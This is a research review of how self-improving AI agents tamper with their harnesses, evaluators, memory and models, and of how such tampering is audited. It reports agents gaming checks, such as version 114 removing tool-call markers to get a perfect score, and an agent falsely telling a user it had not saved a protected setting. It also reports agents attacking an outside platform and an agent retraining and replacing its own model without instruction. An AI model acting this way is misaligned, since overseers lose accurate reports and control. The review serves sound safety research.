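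### Five roles and seven obligations

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examined systems that keep the changes they make to themselves. Harness tampering is a change of this kind that breaks the integrity of how versions are run, scored, selected, recorded or passed on. The paper describes each case by where it occurs and what kind of requirement it breaks.

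They divide the work of a self-improving system into five functional roles:

- **Execution** loads, configures and runs a version.
- **Evaluation** turns the output into scores or judgements.
- **Selection** decides which versions to keep or build on.
- **Recording** stores versions, results and decisions.
- **Propagation** supplies versions, records or memory to later rounds.

They also define seven obligations, which are conditions that must hold. The table gives examples of how a coding agent might break each one.

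| Obligation | What must hold | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A score supports the conclusion that people draw from it | The score rewards long answers instead of correct ones |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it describes | The log lists a failed run as successful |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows the required procedure | The selection code skips a validation step |
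| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions stay within permitted limits | The agent reads the answers to hidden tests |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | A protected object keeps its required contents | The agent changes a test that it should leave alone |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item has the correct version and source attached | A new version receives its parent's score |
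| Required-set completeness | Every required item is present | The average score leaves out failed tasks |

Wang and colleagues illustrate the system with an edit that lets the evaluator calculate the correct accuracy but saves a perfect score instead. They class this as a failure of representational fidelity in recording. The role is recording because the calculation was correct.

The labels do not depend on whether the agent meant to cheat or whether the change helped it. For example, an agent that tidies its logging code and accidentally stops recording runs that time out has still broken required-set completeness. This broad definition is useful for finding faults, because an accidental error can distort the selection rule's results as badly as a deliberate one. However, a high rate of tampering does not necessarily mean that agents often cheat.

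### How well models find tampering

Real self-changes have no verified labels, so Wang and colleagues planted edits in recorded changes from Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, a system that searches for better agent workflows. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the edits in pairs. Both edits in a pair went in the same place and had the same apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation.

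For example, both edits in a pair might make an agent retry a failed task, but the benign edit would record both attempts, while the tampered one would record only the success. Sol wrote the benign edits too, so an auditor can't pick out the tampered ones just by recognising Sol's writing style.

In the classification test, which used 1,765 samples, the auditor saw the whole change and judged a marked section of code. In the localization test, which used 1,801 samples, it had to find the tampered lines itself. The table gives results for some of the auditors. Its last two columns are from the localization test.

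| Auditor | Correct classifications | Tampered edits found | Benign edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 49.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on similar edits | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest classification accuracy. The eight models that worked from a prompt alone found between 24.8% and 86.7% of the tampered edits. The trained Qwen model found most of the tampered edits but also flagged about four in five benign ones, so people would still have to check nearly every edit.

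Even good auditors often gave the wrong label. In the localization test, Luna named the correct role for 40.2% of the tampered edits and the correct obligation for 46.0%, with missed edits counted as wrong. Among the edits it found, it named the correct role a little more than half the time.

The planted edits may also differ from real tampering. Wang and colleagues gave Sol examples of tampering they had found by hand in real runs, but the test measures how well auditors recognise one model's imitations. Models from Sol's family might spot these more easily, although Claude Opus 5, which is from a different family, also did well.

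### What the auditor found in real runs

Wang and colleagues then used Luna to audit the published records of five systems. They chose Luna because it was cheaper, at $7.90 for the localization test compared with $244 for Sol. The audit covered the three systems that had supplied the recorded changes, as well as ADAS, which searches for new agent designs, and ScientistOne, an automated research system. ScientistOne does not develop its own harness, but its agents edit their workspaces and shared settings.

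| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Clean edits per iteration that would give the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 29 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 20 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 15 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 3 |

The last column is a check on how far false alarms could explain the results. Luna flagged 6.3% of the planted benign edits. If an iteration contained ten independent clean edits and Luna flagged each with that probability, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

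1 − 0.937^10 ≈ 0.48.

Luna would then flag about 48% of iterations in a system with no tampering. With twenty edits per iteration, it would flag about 73%, close to the rate for Hyperagents. Three edits per iteration would be enough to match the rate for AFlow.

Some of the findings could still be true. The planted benign edits were designed to resemble tampering, so ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms. Edits in the same change are also not independent. Luna missed about a quarter of the planted tampering, so it probably missed some real cases too.

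But rare tampering is hard to measure with this error rate. Suppose 100 iterations contain 1,000 edits, of which 20 involve tampering. Luna would find about 15 of the 20 and also flag about 62 of the 980 clean edits. That is 0.77 findings per iteration, which is within the range in the table, but four out of five would be false. If 100 of the edits involved tampering, Luna would find about 75 of them and flag about 57 clean edits.

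Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's predictions by hand, but the main paper gives no error rate for real changes. The rates would be much easier to interpret if several people checked a larger sample without seeing Luna's predictions. They would also need to check unflagged changes to estimate how much Luna missed.

### Why a finding is not a break-in

Even a correct finding does not show that an agent crossed a protected boundary. Agents could edit much of the code in these systems, and an agent can break one of the seven obligations inside its own program without changing a fixed component.

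This matters most for Hyperagents, where 59% of the findings concerned evaluation. Because the official evaluation was fixed in the main experiments, these findings probably concern scoring code inside the agents' own programs. For example, an agent that keeps a chart of its progress could change the chart to leave out failures. The official score would stay correct, but the agent may make worse decisions about what to improve next.

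Such an edit still deserves attention, especially if operators rely on the chart. But the 73.6% figure does not measure how often Hyperagents broke into its evaluator. To estimate that rate, researchers would need a list of the parts the agents could not edit and a record of attempts to change them.

The kinds of findings also varied by system. In ADAS, 42% concerned execution; in the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% concerned recording; and in AFlow, nearly half concerned provenance, though that was only about 10 of 21 findings. Wang and colleagues conclude that auditing only one role or obligation would miss much of the tampering. This is plausible, but the exact percentages depend on labels that Luna often got wrong.

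### How findings persist in a lineage

Wang and colleagues also traced the ancestors of the best agent at each iteration and counted the findings that remained. The final best agents carried an average of 5.2 findings in Hyperagents, 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. The published records for ADAS lacked the information needed to reconstruct its lineages.

In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some edits from the first ten iterations survived selection and were still present in the final agents after 80 to 100 iterations. But an edit that Luna wrongly flagged once would also count as a finding in every descendant that kept it.

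The totals also do not show that tampering helped these agents win, because inheritance alone could produce totals this high. Hyperagents averaged 0.94 findings per iteration, so a lineage of six ordinary versions would carry about 5.6 findings if no later version removed any. That is slightly more than the final best agents carried.

To test whether selection favours tampering, researchers could compare versions that became parents with other versions from the same period. They could also remove a suspect edit, rerun the version and see whether its official score falls. If the score stays the same, the edit did not help the version survive, although it may still have corrupted a record.

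### What a red-team test should specify

In a red-team test, researchers deliberately look for ways a system can fail. Such a test of a self-improving agent would need a clear boundary, separate counts of attempts and successes, and many generations. Each existing study covers only part of this.

| Study | What was off limits | Length of each trial | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
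| Zelikman and colleagues | The sandbox setting | One revision | Proposals |
| Hossain and Mahmud | Six configuration settings | One or two requests | Attempts and saved changes |
| Atinafu and Cohen | The evaluator and test data, depending on the rules | One episode | Attempts and successes |
| Wang and colleagues | Whatever would break one of seven general obligations | Up to about 100 iterations | Findings in changes already made |

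The protected list should name every part that the agent must not change. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives an example of why a single category such as "self-improvement" is too vague. An agent might edit a test so that it accepts incomplete work, give a new tool permission to write files, and switch off the approval step for that tool. These changes affect the evaluator, the agent's powers and human control, so a test should report them separately.

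The list should also include which changes are allowed. Hossain and Mahmud included legitimate requests, such as changing a model setting, to check that their protection did not block useful work. Without such requests, a system that refused every change would get a perfect safety score.

**Access** includes what the agent can read, write and run. Hossain and Mahmud's check covered only one tool. A coding agent usually has a command line too and could use it to edit the settings file directly, so a test of such an agent needs to cover that route. Before calling any model, Hossain and Mahmud also confirmed that each protected setting could change when nothing blocked it. Otherwise, if a technical fault kept a setting from changing, the result could be mistaken for restraint by the agent.

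Whether an agent tampers depends on its instructions as much as its tools. In Hossain and Mahmud's early trials, the model changed nothing because the requests did not permit it to edit its settings. In the main trials, every request gave permission. Researchers should therefore publish their test instructions, vary the wording, and include requests that put the agent under pressure. When Hossain and Mahmud used requests designed to get round their protection, the frontier model attempted a protected change in 33 of 98 cases and saved none. In the same kind of test without the protection, 31 of 51 cases ended with such a change.

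**The number of generations** has to be large enough for rare edits to appear and for selection to act on them. Researchers should fix this number in advance and publish the complete lineage, including rejected versions. If the rules become stricter during a run, they should retest archived versions. Shah and Kathrotia warn that unsafe versions can otherwise stay in the archive because of their old scores.

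Attempts and successes need to be counted separately. Hossain and Mahmud describe a test of another safeguard in which no harmful action succeeded, but the models hadn't attempted any, so the safeguard was never used. Their configuration check was used, and it worked: in a single trial of each request on two newer models, the models tried to change the configuration in 15 of 24 cases, and no changes were saved.

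Researchers should count tampering from the agent's actions and the resulting files, because the agent's own account may be wrong. In one of Hossain and Mahmud's trials, the agent saved a protected setting and then told the user that it could not. Researchers also need to record exactly what the harness sends to the model. Hossain and Mahmud found that their software had placed the user's request after the actions taken in response to it. In 23 of 36 replies, one model said that the change had happened before the user asked for it.

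To test a coding agent, researchers might choose the test script, permission settings, selection script and log as the protected files. They would lock these files in half of the runs and use unlocked, disposable copies inside a closed sandbox in the other half. For each run, they would record whether the agent tried to change a protected file, whether the file changed, and whether the change affected the agent's score or later versions. The unlocked runs would show what the lock had prevented, which Ganesan's experiments with the Infinity Machine could not show.

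The researchers should count independent runs as well as generations, because versions in the same run share ancestors. If 20 locked runs of 80 generations each produced no successful change, that would be 1,600 generations but only 20 independent trials. At 95% confidence, the true share of runs with a successful change could still be as high as about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs with no successes.

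## How fixed parts are influenced without being edited

An agent can change what a fixed component does through indirect channels, without editing it. A test that counts only edits to protected files will miss these channels. Each one depends on a false assumption that designers made about the component's inputs, and the table sorts the channels by that assumption.

| Channel | What the designers assume | How the assumption can fail |
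|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the evaluator | The records that the evaluator reads describe what happened | The agent changes how it keeps the records |
| Memory, skills and settings from earlier runs | Material that was safe to save is safe to reuse | The material affects the agent in a situation it did not come from |
| Training and benchmark data | An agent that does well on the tasks has learned what the operator wants | The tasks reward something else |
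| Human reviewers | A reviewer judges each change independently of the agent | The agent's explanation and earlier code shape the judgement |
| Outside systems | The agent can reach only what its permissions cover | A shared service or an old password provides another route |

### Inputs to the evaluator

Zhang and colleagues also used their Darwin Gödel Machine to address a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model behind their agents. When a conversation grew very long, the model tended to write out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none.

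The experiment ran for 150 iterations and scored each version on three SWE-bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues considered three enough because an agent that invented tool calls on one task would probably do so on others. On each task, a version could earn up to one point for a log without invented calls and, if there were none, up to one more for using tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average across tasks, with a maximum of 2.

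The agent's code wrote special markers into its log whenever a tool really ran. Checking functions then searched the model's ordinary text for the same markers, because a marker there meant the model was imitating a tool call. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification and told the agents not to change the markers.

Version 96 scored 1.67, the second highest. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool calls to make invented calls easier to detect, then tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented result from the model's text when no tool had run. Such deletion does not stop the model from inventing results, but it can stop the agent from relying on them. Zhang and colleagues judged that version 96 had solved part of the problem without objective hacking.

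Version 114 reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. The second removed the markers and recorded tool calls in a different format. The checking functions then found no markers in the model's text and reported no invented calls, although the fault remained. A comment in the new code described the change as a move to a structured format, so a reviewer could easily have mistaken it for routine cleanup.

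The agent did not edit the checking functions and could not see them while it modified itself. The functions worked as written, but they relied on the agent's own code to keep writing the markers, and only an instruction protected that code. The false score also made version 114 more likely than version 96 to become a parent, other things being equal.

The agents hacked the objective more often when they could see the checking functions. Zhang and colleagues give no rates, so it is unclear how much hiding the functions helped, but it did not stop version 114 from hacking the objective.

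A stronger defence is to have a fixed process write the records that the evaluator reads. In *L3M*, for example, only the harness writes the log, and it stores each record before starting the action it authorises. An agent in this setup could not remove the markers of real tool calls, but it would still supply the model's text, so the evaluator would have to check every tool result mentioned in that text against the log.

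The same problem can affect measurements of the physical world. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) contrasts editing the program that checks a robot's grasp with moving the camera so that a slipping grasp is out of view. Locking the program prevents the edit but not the camera move. The paper proposes judging success using a source that the robot's updates cannot rewrite, such as separate instruments, write-protected raw measurements or human review.

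If the evaluator is a language model, an agent can learn to write outputs that the model tends to rate highly. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting final results using a different evaluator or different criteria from those that guided the search.

Whether a proof gate would have stopped version 114 depends on what it required the agent to prove. The agent might have been able to prove that its score would rise, since it did rise, but it could not have proved that every tool call still leaves a marker, because the new code removed the markers. To require the second proof, designers would have had to know in advance that the markers mattered. They might instead have used an axiom that text without markers contains no invented calls, which was reasonable for the original agent but false for version 114.

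### Candidates that can predict the gate

Visible checks also cause a problem in theory. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that a candidate can defeat any gate required to accept all improvements and reject all other changes, if the candidate can predict the gate's decision.

Suppose that the current program scores 0, and that a new program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1. The gate G reads a program's code and always finishes with a decision. Now take a candidate C that works as follows:

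1. C runs G on C's own code.
2. If G accepts C, C outputs 0.
3. If G rejects C, C outputs 1.

If G accepts C, it has accepted a program no better than the current one, and if it rejects C, it has rejected an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program like C, which uses its own code, can exist, so no gate that always finishes can be right about every candidate.

A proof gate with sound rules and true axioms would reject C, because accepting it would require proving something false. The gate would miss an improvement, which is the usual weakness of proof gates, but it would not adopt a bad change, a more dangerous mistake.

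The theorem concerns the worst possible candidate, so it gives no estimate of how often real agents would produce one. C also has to run the gate to calculate its decision, which C cannot do if the gate uses test data that the agent cannot read. That is another reason to hide some of the tests, although an agent might still guess the decision from earlier decisions.

### Memory, skills and settings from earlier runs

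Anything an agent saves in one run can become an input to the next, so an agent with a frozen model can behave differently as its memory grows.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless memories could make an agent less safe. The agents first did ordinary tasks on websites or in a simulated household and saved what they had learned, then received harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on BrowserART, a web benchmark. In the last column, extra instructions of the same length replaced the memories.

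| Model | Before saving memories | With memories | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The memories made all five models less safe. The extra instructions had little effect, so the cause was the content of the memories, not the longer prompt. In another experiment, where the memory was fixed during testing, harmful requests succeeded more often for all seven models on all three benchmarks.

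Zhao and colleagues found that in cases that had changed from safe to unsafe, most memories described how to carry out a task and gave no guidance on when to refuse. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, although each memory was harmless. Memories of refused requests reduced the effect but led the agents to refuse some harmless tasks too.

Part of the increase reflects greater ability rather than less caution. In about 18–39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which let the agent complete a harmful task it would otherwise have failed. On BrowserART, this explained at most 17% of cases.

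A saved evaluator can affect later learning even more directly. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a simulated robot run in which the agent saved its own program for recognising success. The program later classified 699 attempts as successful, but 91% of them had failed. The run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two similar runs without the program. With so few runs, other differences may explain part of the gap. The error was not deliberate, so a check for deliberate tampering would not have caught it.

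Skills can cause similar problems. *SkillFlow* (2026) found that incorrect early skills could keep lowering an agent's performance on later tasks. Changes to the harness can last just as long. Wang and colleagues found that suspected tampering from early rounds remained in some final agents.

One defence is to retest stored material as new evidence arrives. *Skill-V* (2026) treats each skill as a versioned claim that later results can disprove. If a skill's checklist approves a failed run, the checklist is probably too lenient, and if it rejects a successful run, it may be too strict. This works only if something outside the skill library can tell whether a run succeeded. Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest designers should test the whole memory on harmful requests, because checking entries one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

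Another defence is to limit how far a change can spread. In *L3M*, an agent can edit its own copy of the files that describe its role, but only a human can publish those edits to the shared version that new agents start from. A bad instruction can still affect the agent that wrote it, but it does not automatically reach new agents.

A proof gate can help establish where a memory came from. *PerMIT* (2026) gives machine-checked theorems about the integrity of an agent's memory. The theorems hold even if an attacker writes the contents of untrusted memory blocks, tool outputs and pasted text. But they assume that the attacker controls neither the labels on the blocks nor the user's typed commands, and that the software correctly distinguishes typed from pasted text. They do not show that a memory from a trusted source will have a good effect on the model. The memories in the experiments by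 Zhao and colleagues came from the agents' own harmless tasks, so they would have passed a check of their origin.

### Training and benchmark data

An agent can also pick up a fault from the tasks that guide its improvement. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found that poisoned benchmarks can contaminate later versions of self-modifying coding agents. The contamination often persists, although the attack is not guaranteed to succeed.

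A locked evaluator does not solve this problem, because it will score the wrong task as reliably as the right one. Operators need to control where the tasks come from and protect their copies of them. They should also test the final agent on tasks from an independent source, including some that check for security faults. Otherwise, a fault that the benchmark rewards will look like an improvement. When an agent trains its own successor model, the training data needs similar protection.

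*EvoSkill v2* (2026) strictly isolates the machine that improves the agent's skills. Before the agent writes its first skill, a fixed component divides the tasks into training, validation and test sets. The machine receives only training attempts and their scores, so it cannot read the test answers or drop the tasks it fails.

But isolation does not correct bad tasks or a faulty grader. An earlier version of the system found a defect in a grader, so the user must now supply and check the grader before the run.

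A proof gate would have the same weakness. If its utility function is the score on a set of tasks, a valid proof can show that a change raises that score even if the tasks are bad. Proving that the change will help with future work requires an axiom connecting the tasks to that work, and poisoned tasks make the axiom false.

### Human reviewers

An agent usually cannot edit the person who reviews its changes, but it can influence that person's judgement. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined how this might happen with coding agents inside AI laboratories in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. These agents may be able to change the software that trains and evaluates later models, so their ordinary coding work can affect their successors.

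The paper is a hazard analysis, not an experiment. Carlucci and colleagues modeled a typical developer from public documents and applied three methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. These methods are used to find harm that can arise from how parts interact, even when no single part fails.

Carlucci and colleagues model a reviewer who receives an agent's code together with the agent's explanation of it. They argue that the explanation can lead even a careful reviewer to confirm what the agent meant to do without judging the code independently. For example, an agent might explain that it removed a slow check because another function does the same job. The reviewer may then confirm that the check was slow and that the other function exists, but miss a case that only the old check covered.

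A second problem can build up over months:

1. The agent writes code, tests and documentation.
2. Reviewers approve them, and they become part of the company's software.
3. The agent reads that software as background for its next task.
4. Reviewers and tests compare the new work with software that the agent helped to write.

If the agent repeatedly makes the same mistake, that mistake can become part of the standard for judging its later work. Suppose a project starts with 1,000 tests written by people and adds 100 a month, of which the agent writes 80. After a year, the agent will have written 960 of the 2,200 tests, or about 44%. Those tests can share the agent's blind spots even if nobody weakened them on purpose.

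Monitoring may not correct these mistakes in time. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring that reviews an agent's work after the session ends. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports a delay of about 30 minutes for OpenAI. A reviewer could therefore approve a change before any warning arrives.

The safeguards can also weaken together, because the same policies may guide the developer, the agent, the reviewer and the monitor. If the company gradually adds exceptions and removes alerts that seem unnecessary, a problem that gets past one safeguard becomes more likely to get past the others. A new model can create a gap immediately, because the monitor's settings still suit the old one.

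These risks are plausible, but the analysis does not show how common or serious they are. Carlucci and colleagues did not observe reviewers at work, and they say confirming the patterns would require internal data. One of their methods assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls. They used language models to help suggest patterns, and discarded a pattern about leaking data because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic.

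They recommend that companies track whether oversight still works. Useful measures include the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, the quality of sampled reviews, the delay between an alert and a response, and the number and age of permission exceptions. Companies would publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. A company could also ask reviewers to read the code before the explanation and keep some tests that agents can neither write nor edit.

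*L3M* protects part of the approval process. An agent may edit a build file, which contains instructions for assembling a program, but only a human can approve it. The approval is tied to a hash of the exact contents the human read, so any later edit cancels it. This stops an agent from swapping the file after approval, but it does not make the reviewer's judgement more independent.

A proof gate can avoid some of the problem. If a proof shows that new code checks permission before every file access, a persuasive explanation cannot affect whether the proof is valid. But people still have to choose what the agent must prove, and the agent's explanation could influence that choice. It would also be unsafe to include an axiom that reviewers reject harmful changes, because anchoring makes reviewers' judgment less independent.

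### Outside systems

A permission layer protects only the routes that pass through it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026 were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. These agents were taking a test rather than producing new versions of themselves, but the incident is still relevant because designers of self-improving agents also rely on isolation to keep an agent away from its evaluator.

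*AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, states that its guarantees hold only if three adapters are the only routes to language models, tools and storage. An agent may already have other routes, such as a password that works elsewhere, direct access to files, or a way to pass information through the software that coordinates several agents. Operators therefore have to find and close these routes before relying on the adapters, and check again whenever they connect a new service.

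Closing those routes still does not control what happens beyond them. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a permission system for self-evolving agents, but does not claim that the system stops untrusted text from changing a model's plan or a trusted recipient from forwarding data. If a company lets an agent send reports to a supplier's server, for instance, the permission system can check the address but not what the supplier does with the reports. The company would have to limit what the reports contain or make its own arrangements with the supplier.

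A proof gate can show that a change leaves the permission checks in place, but the proof depends on a description of the surrounding system. *L3M* proves that none of its file tools can name a path leading out of the agent's permitted folders. The proof covers the text of the path, but some files are links that redirect a program to another location, so a path can look safe and still lead outside. *L3M* therefore checks links separately when a tool runs. Its designers could add that check because they knew about file links, but nobody can write an axiom or a check for a connection they do not know exists.

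## What happens to learned behaviour when part of the system is frozen

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for malicious software. These refusals are learned behaviour because they depend on the model's weights, not on a rule in the harness (the code around the model). Operators of a self-improving agent might hope to preserve the refusals by freezing the weights and letting only the harness change. They could also freeze the harness and let the agent retrain its model. Researchers who measured safety before and after each kind of change usually found that it got worse.

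Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They studied changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the arrangement of model calls that produces an answer). Only changes to the model alter the weights.

### Memory around a frozen model

In the tests with frozen weights, refusals fell most when an agent used its own memory. SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified and saved strategies from its attempts. Shao and colleagues then sent it requests to write harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

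The last two figures add up to 75%, so about a quarter of the requests apparently ended in neither a refusal nor working harmful code. The agent refused much less often than before, but its attempts often failed. A more capable model that refused as rarely might succeed more often.

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmless memories made agents less safe, but they measured smaller changes across more models. They built a memory from ordinary tasks, then froze it along with the weights. On average across seven models, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 47% to 59% on BrowserART, from 49% to 52% on a second web benchmark and from 22% to 30% on household tasks. The largest rise for any model was 14 percentage points, compared with 20 for SE-Agent. Shao and colleagues tested only one model in the SE-Agent experiment, so its result is a poor guide to the typical size of the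 effect.

Zhao and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-32B for further evidence that the content of the memories was the cause, rather than the longer prompt. They estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the output. The memories kept a strong influence through the model's deeper layers, while the influence of extra instructions of the same length faded.

When agents kept adding memories during the tests, their success rates for harmful requests rose sharply at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. Agents whose memories included completed harmful tasks became even less safe, though memories of refusals largely offset this.

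Memory can also change an agent's behaviour when nobody asks for anything harmful. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and their ratings. In one case, a medical agent whose memory favoured reassurance suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Several leading models, including GPT-5, followed the history and acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the memory, no model acted against those interests in any case.

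Because Shao and colleagues wrote these histories themselves, the results show how models respond to a misleading memory but not how often agents would form one. They also ran a simulated customer-service agent that built its own memory over 100 rounds. The agent's safety was stable until about round 60 and then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Each check used only ten questions, so the exact size and timing of the collapse are uncertain.

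Freezing the weights still has an advantage, because operators can undo the damage by deleting the memory. Ren and colleagues describe harness changes as faster and easier to reverse than weight changes. But deleting the whole memory also removes anything useful the agent learned, and there may be no single bad entry to delete instead.

### Workflows and tools around a frozen model

A harness can also make refusals rarer without changing the model. Shao and colleagues used AFlow to improve a workflow for short Python problems, with Qwen2.5-72B as the model. The workflow started as a single model call. After 20 rounds, the best version made three independent attempts and chose among them. On requests for harmful code, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

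The final step tended to prefer detailed answers, and a harmful program is usually more detailed than a refusal. Suppose that the model refuses each attempt with probability 0.363, that the attempts are independent, and that the final step picks a refusal only when all three attempts are refusals. The workflow would then refuse with probability

0.363³ ≈ 0.048.

This is close to the observed 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, because the model probably refuses some requests nearly every time and others almost never. But the calculation shows that a workflow can remove most of a model's refusals even if the model is as likely to refuse as before. The selection rule didn't penalise this, because it scored workflows only on ordinary programming.

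The experiments on tools are weaker evidence of drift. Shao and colleagues used 25 pairs of tasks to test agents based on eight models. The agent could write a tool in the first task of each pair and reuse it in the second, where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, with rates ranging from 56% for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The tool itself was flawed in just over half of these failures, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool unsafely.

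There is no score from before the agents began making tools, so it is unclear from these figures whether the agents became less careful or were equally careless throughout. Reusing a tool can still make such a mistake more harmful. In a separate example, an agent made a tool that removed names, phone numbers and other listed details from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in patients' ages and postal codes, which could allow someone to identify them.

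Agents were also poor at spotting danger in tools that other people had written. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each one into a tool. The highest refusal rate among the six models was only 7.28%.

### How much simple remedies recovered

Shao and colleagues tried adding a short instruction to the prompt. For memory, they instructed the agent to treat past experience as reference material and make its own decision. For the workflow, they added an instruction to consider safety when combining the attempts in the final step.

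| Measure | Original agent | After self-improvement | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful coding requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory: choices against the interests of users or the business | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow: harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
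| Workflow: harmful coding requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The instructions reversed about 20% to 38% of each change. They take little effort to add, so they are worth including, but they do not restore the original behaviour. If the agent can edit its own prompt, the instructions also need protection, since the agent may delete them while tidying up, as Zelikman and colleagues' improver deleted its written limits.

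An instruction to check outside projects for safety helped much more. The refusal rate for malicious projects rose from 7.28% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The models could apparently detect much of the danger but did not check for it unless told to. They still accepted about three in ten malicious projects, and a designer would also need to know how many safe projects the instruction blocks. Shao and colleagues propose scanning every new tool for flaws and having a second model check it before each reuse, but they did not test this.

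### Retraining the model

The opposite arrangement, in which the weights change, did not preserve safe behaviour either. Shao and colleagues tested models from three self-training systems:

- In Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them.
- AgentGen creates simulated environments and planning tasks to train an agent.
- SEAgent trains a computer-using agent on tasks chosen to address its recent failures.

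Every model trained on data it had generated became less safe. SEAgent became less safe in most categories of risk, began to carry out harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and no longer avoided phishing websites. In a 200-step Absolute-Zero run tested every ten steps, safety declined gradually instead of collapsing as it had in the customer-service agent.

The Absolute-Zero models are less informative about trained refusals because some of them started from base models, which have not had the usual refusal training. AgentGen and SEAgent started from models with more training, so their decline in safety is better evidence that self-training can erode behaviour that developers trained in. Shao and colleagues also found that safety fell even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so filtering out harmful examples would not be enough to prevent the decline.

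Ren and colleagues describe learning through the weights as slower but more stable than learning through the harness. This stability helps an agent keep new skills, but it also makes it harder to restore refusals it has lost. After a short round of safety training, one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Operators who kept a copy of the old weights could go back to them but would lose the new skills.

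An agent may also be able to change its weights without ordinary training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes how an open model edited its own weights directly. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. A higher mathematics score does not show whether the edited model still refuses what it refused before, so such an edit would need a separate safety test. The researchers want a person to approve every model this process produces.

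### An agent that replaced its own model

In these self-training experiments, people had set up the system so that the model would change. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, examined whether an agent would change its model unasked. Its *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes controlled experiments with a coding agent that had a routine maintenance task. The same model ran both the agent and the application it was maintaining, and the agent could access the model's weights. The agent retrained the model and put the new version into use, although nobody had told it to train a model, change any weights or install a replacement. Future copies of the agent would also run on the changed model.

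The agent did not need to want a different version of itself for this to happen. Its task was to make the application give better answers, and a better model was one way to do that. The task was fixed, but the agent could change things outside its scope, so it was wrong to assume that repairing the application would affect only the application.

According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, Irregular staged the tests with one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which it trained to refuse questions about some invented competitors. The testers then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. After the agent retrained the model, the model no longer refused questions about those competitors.

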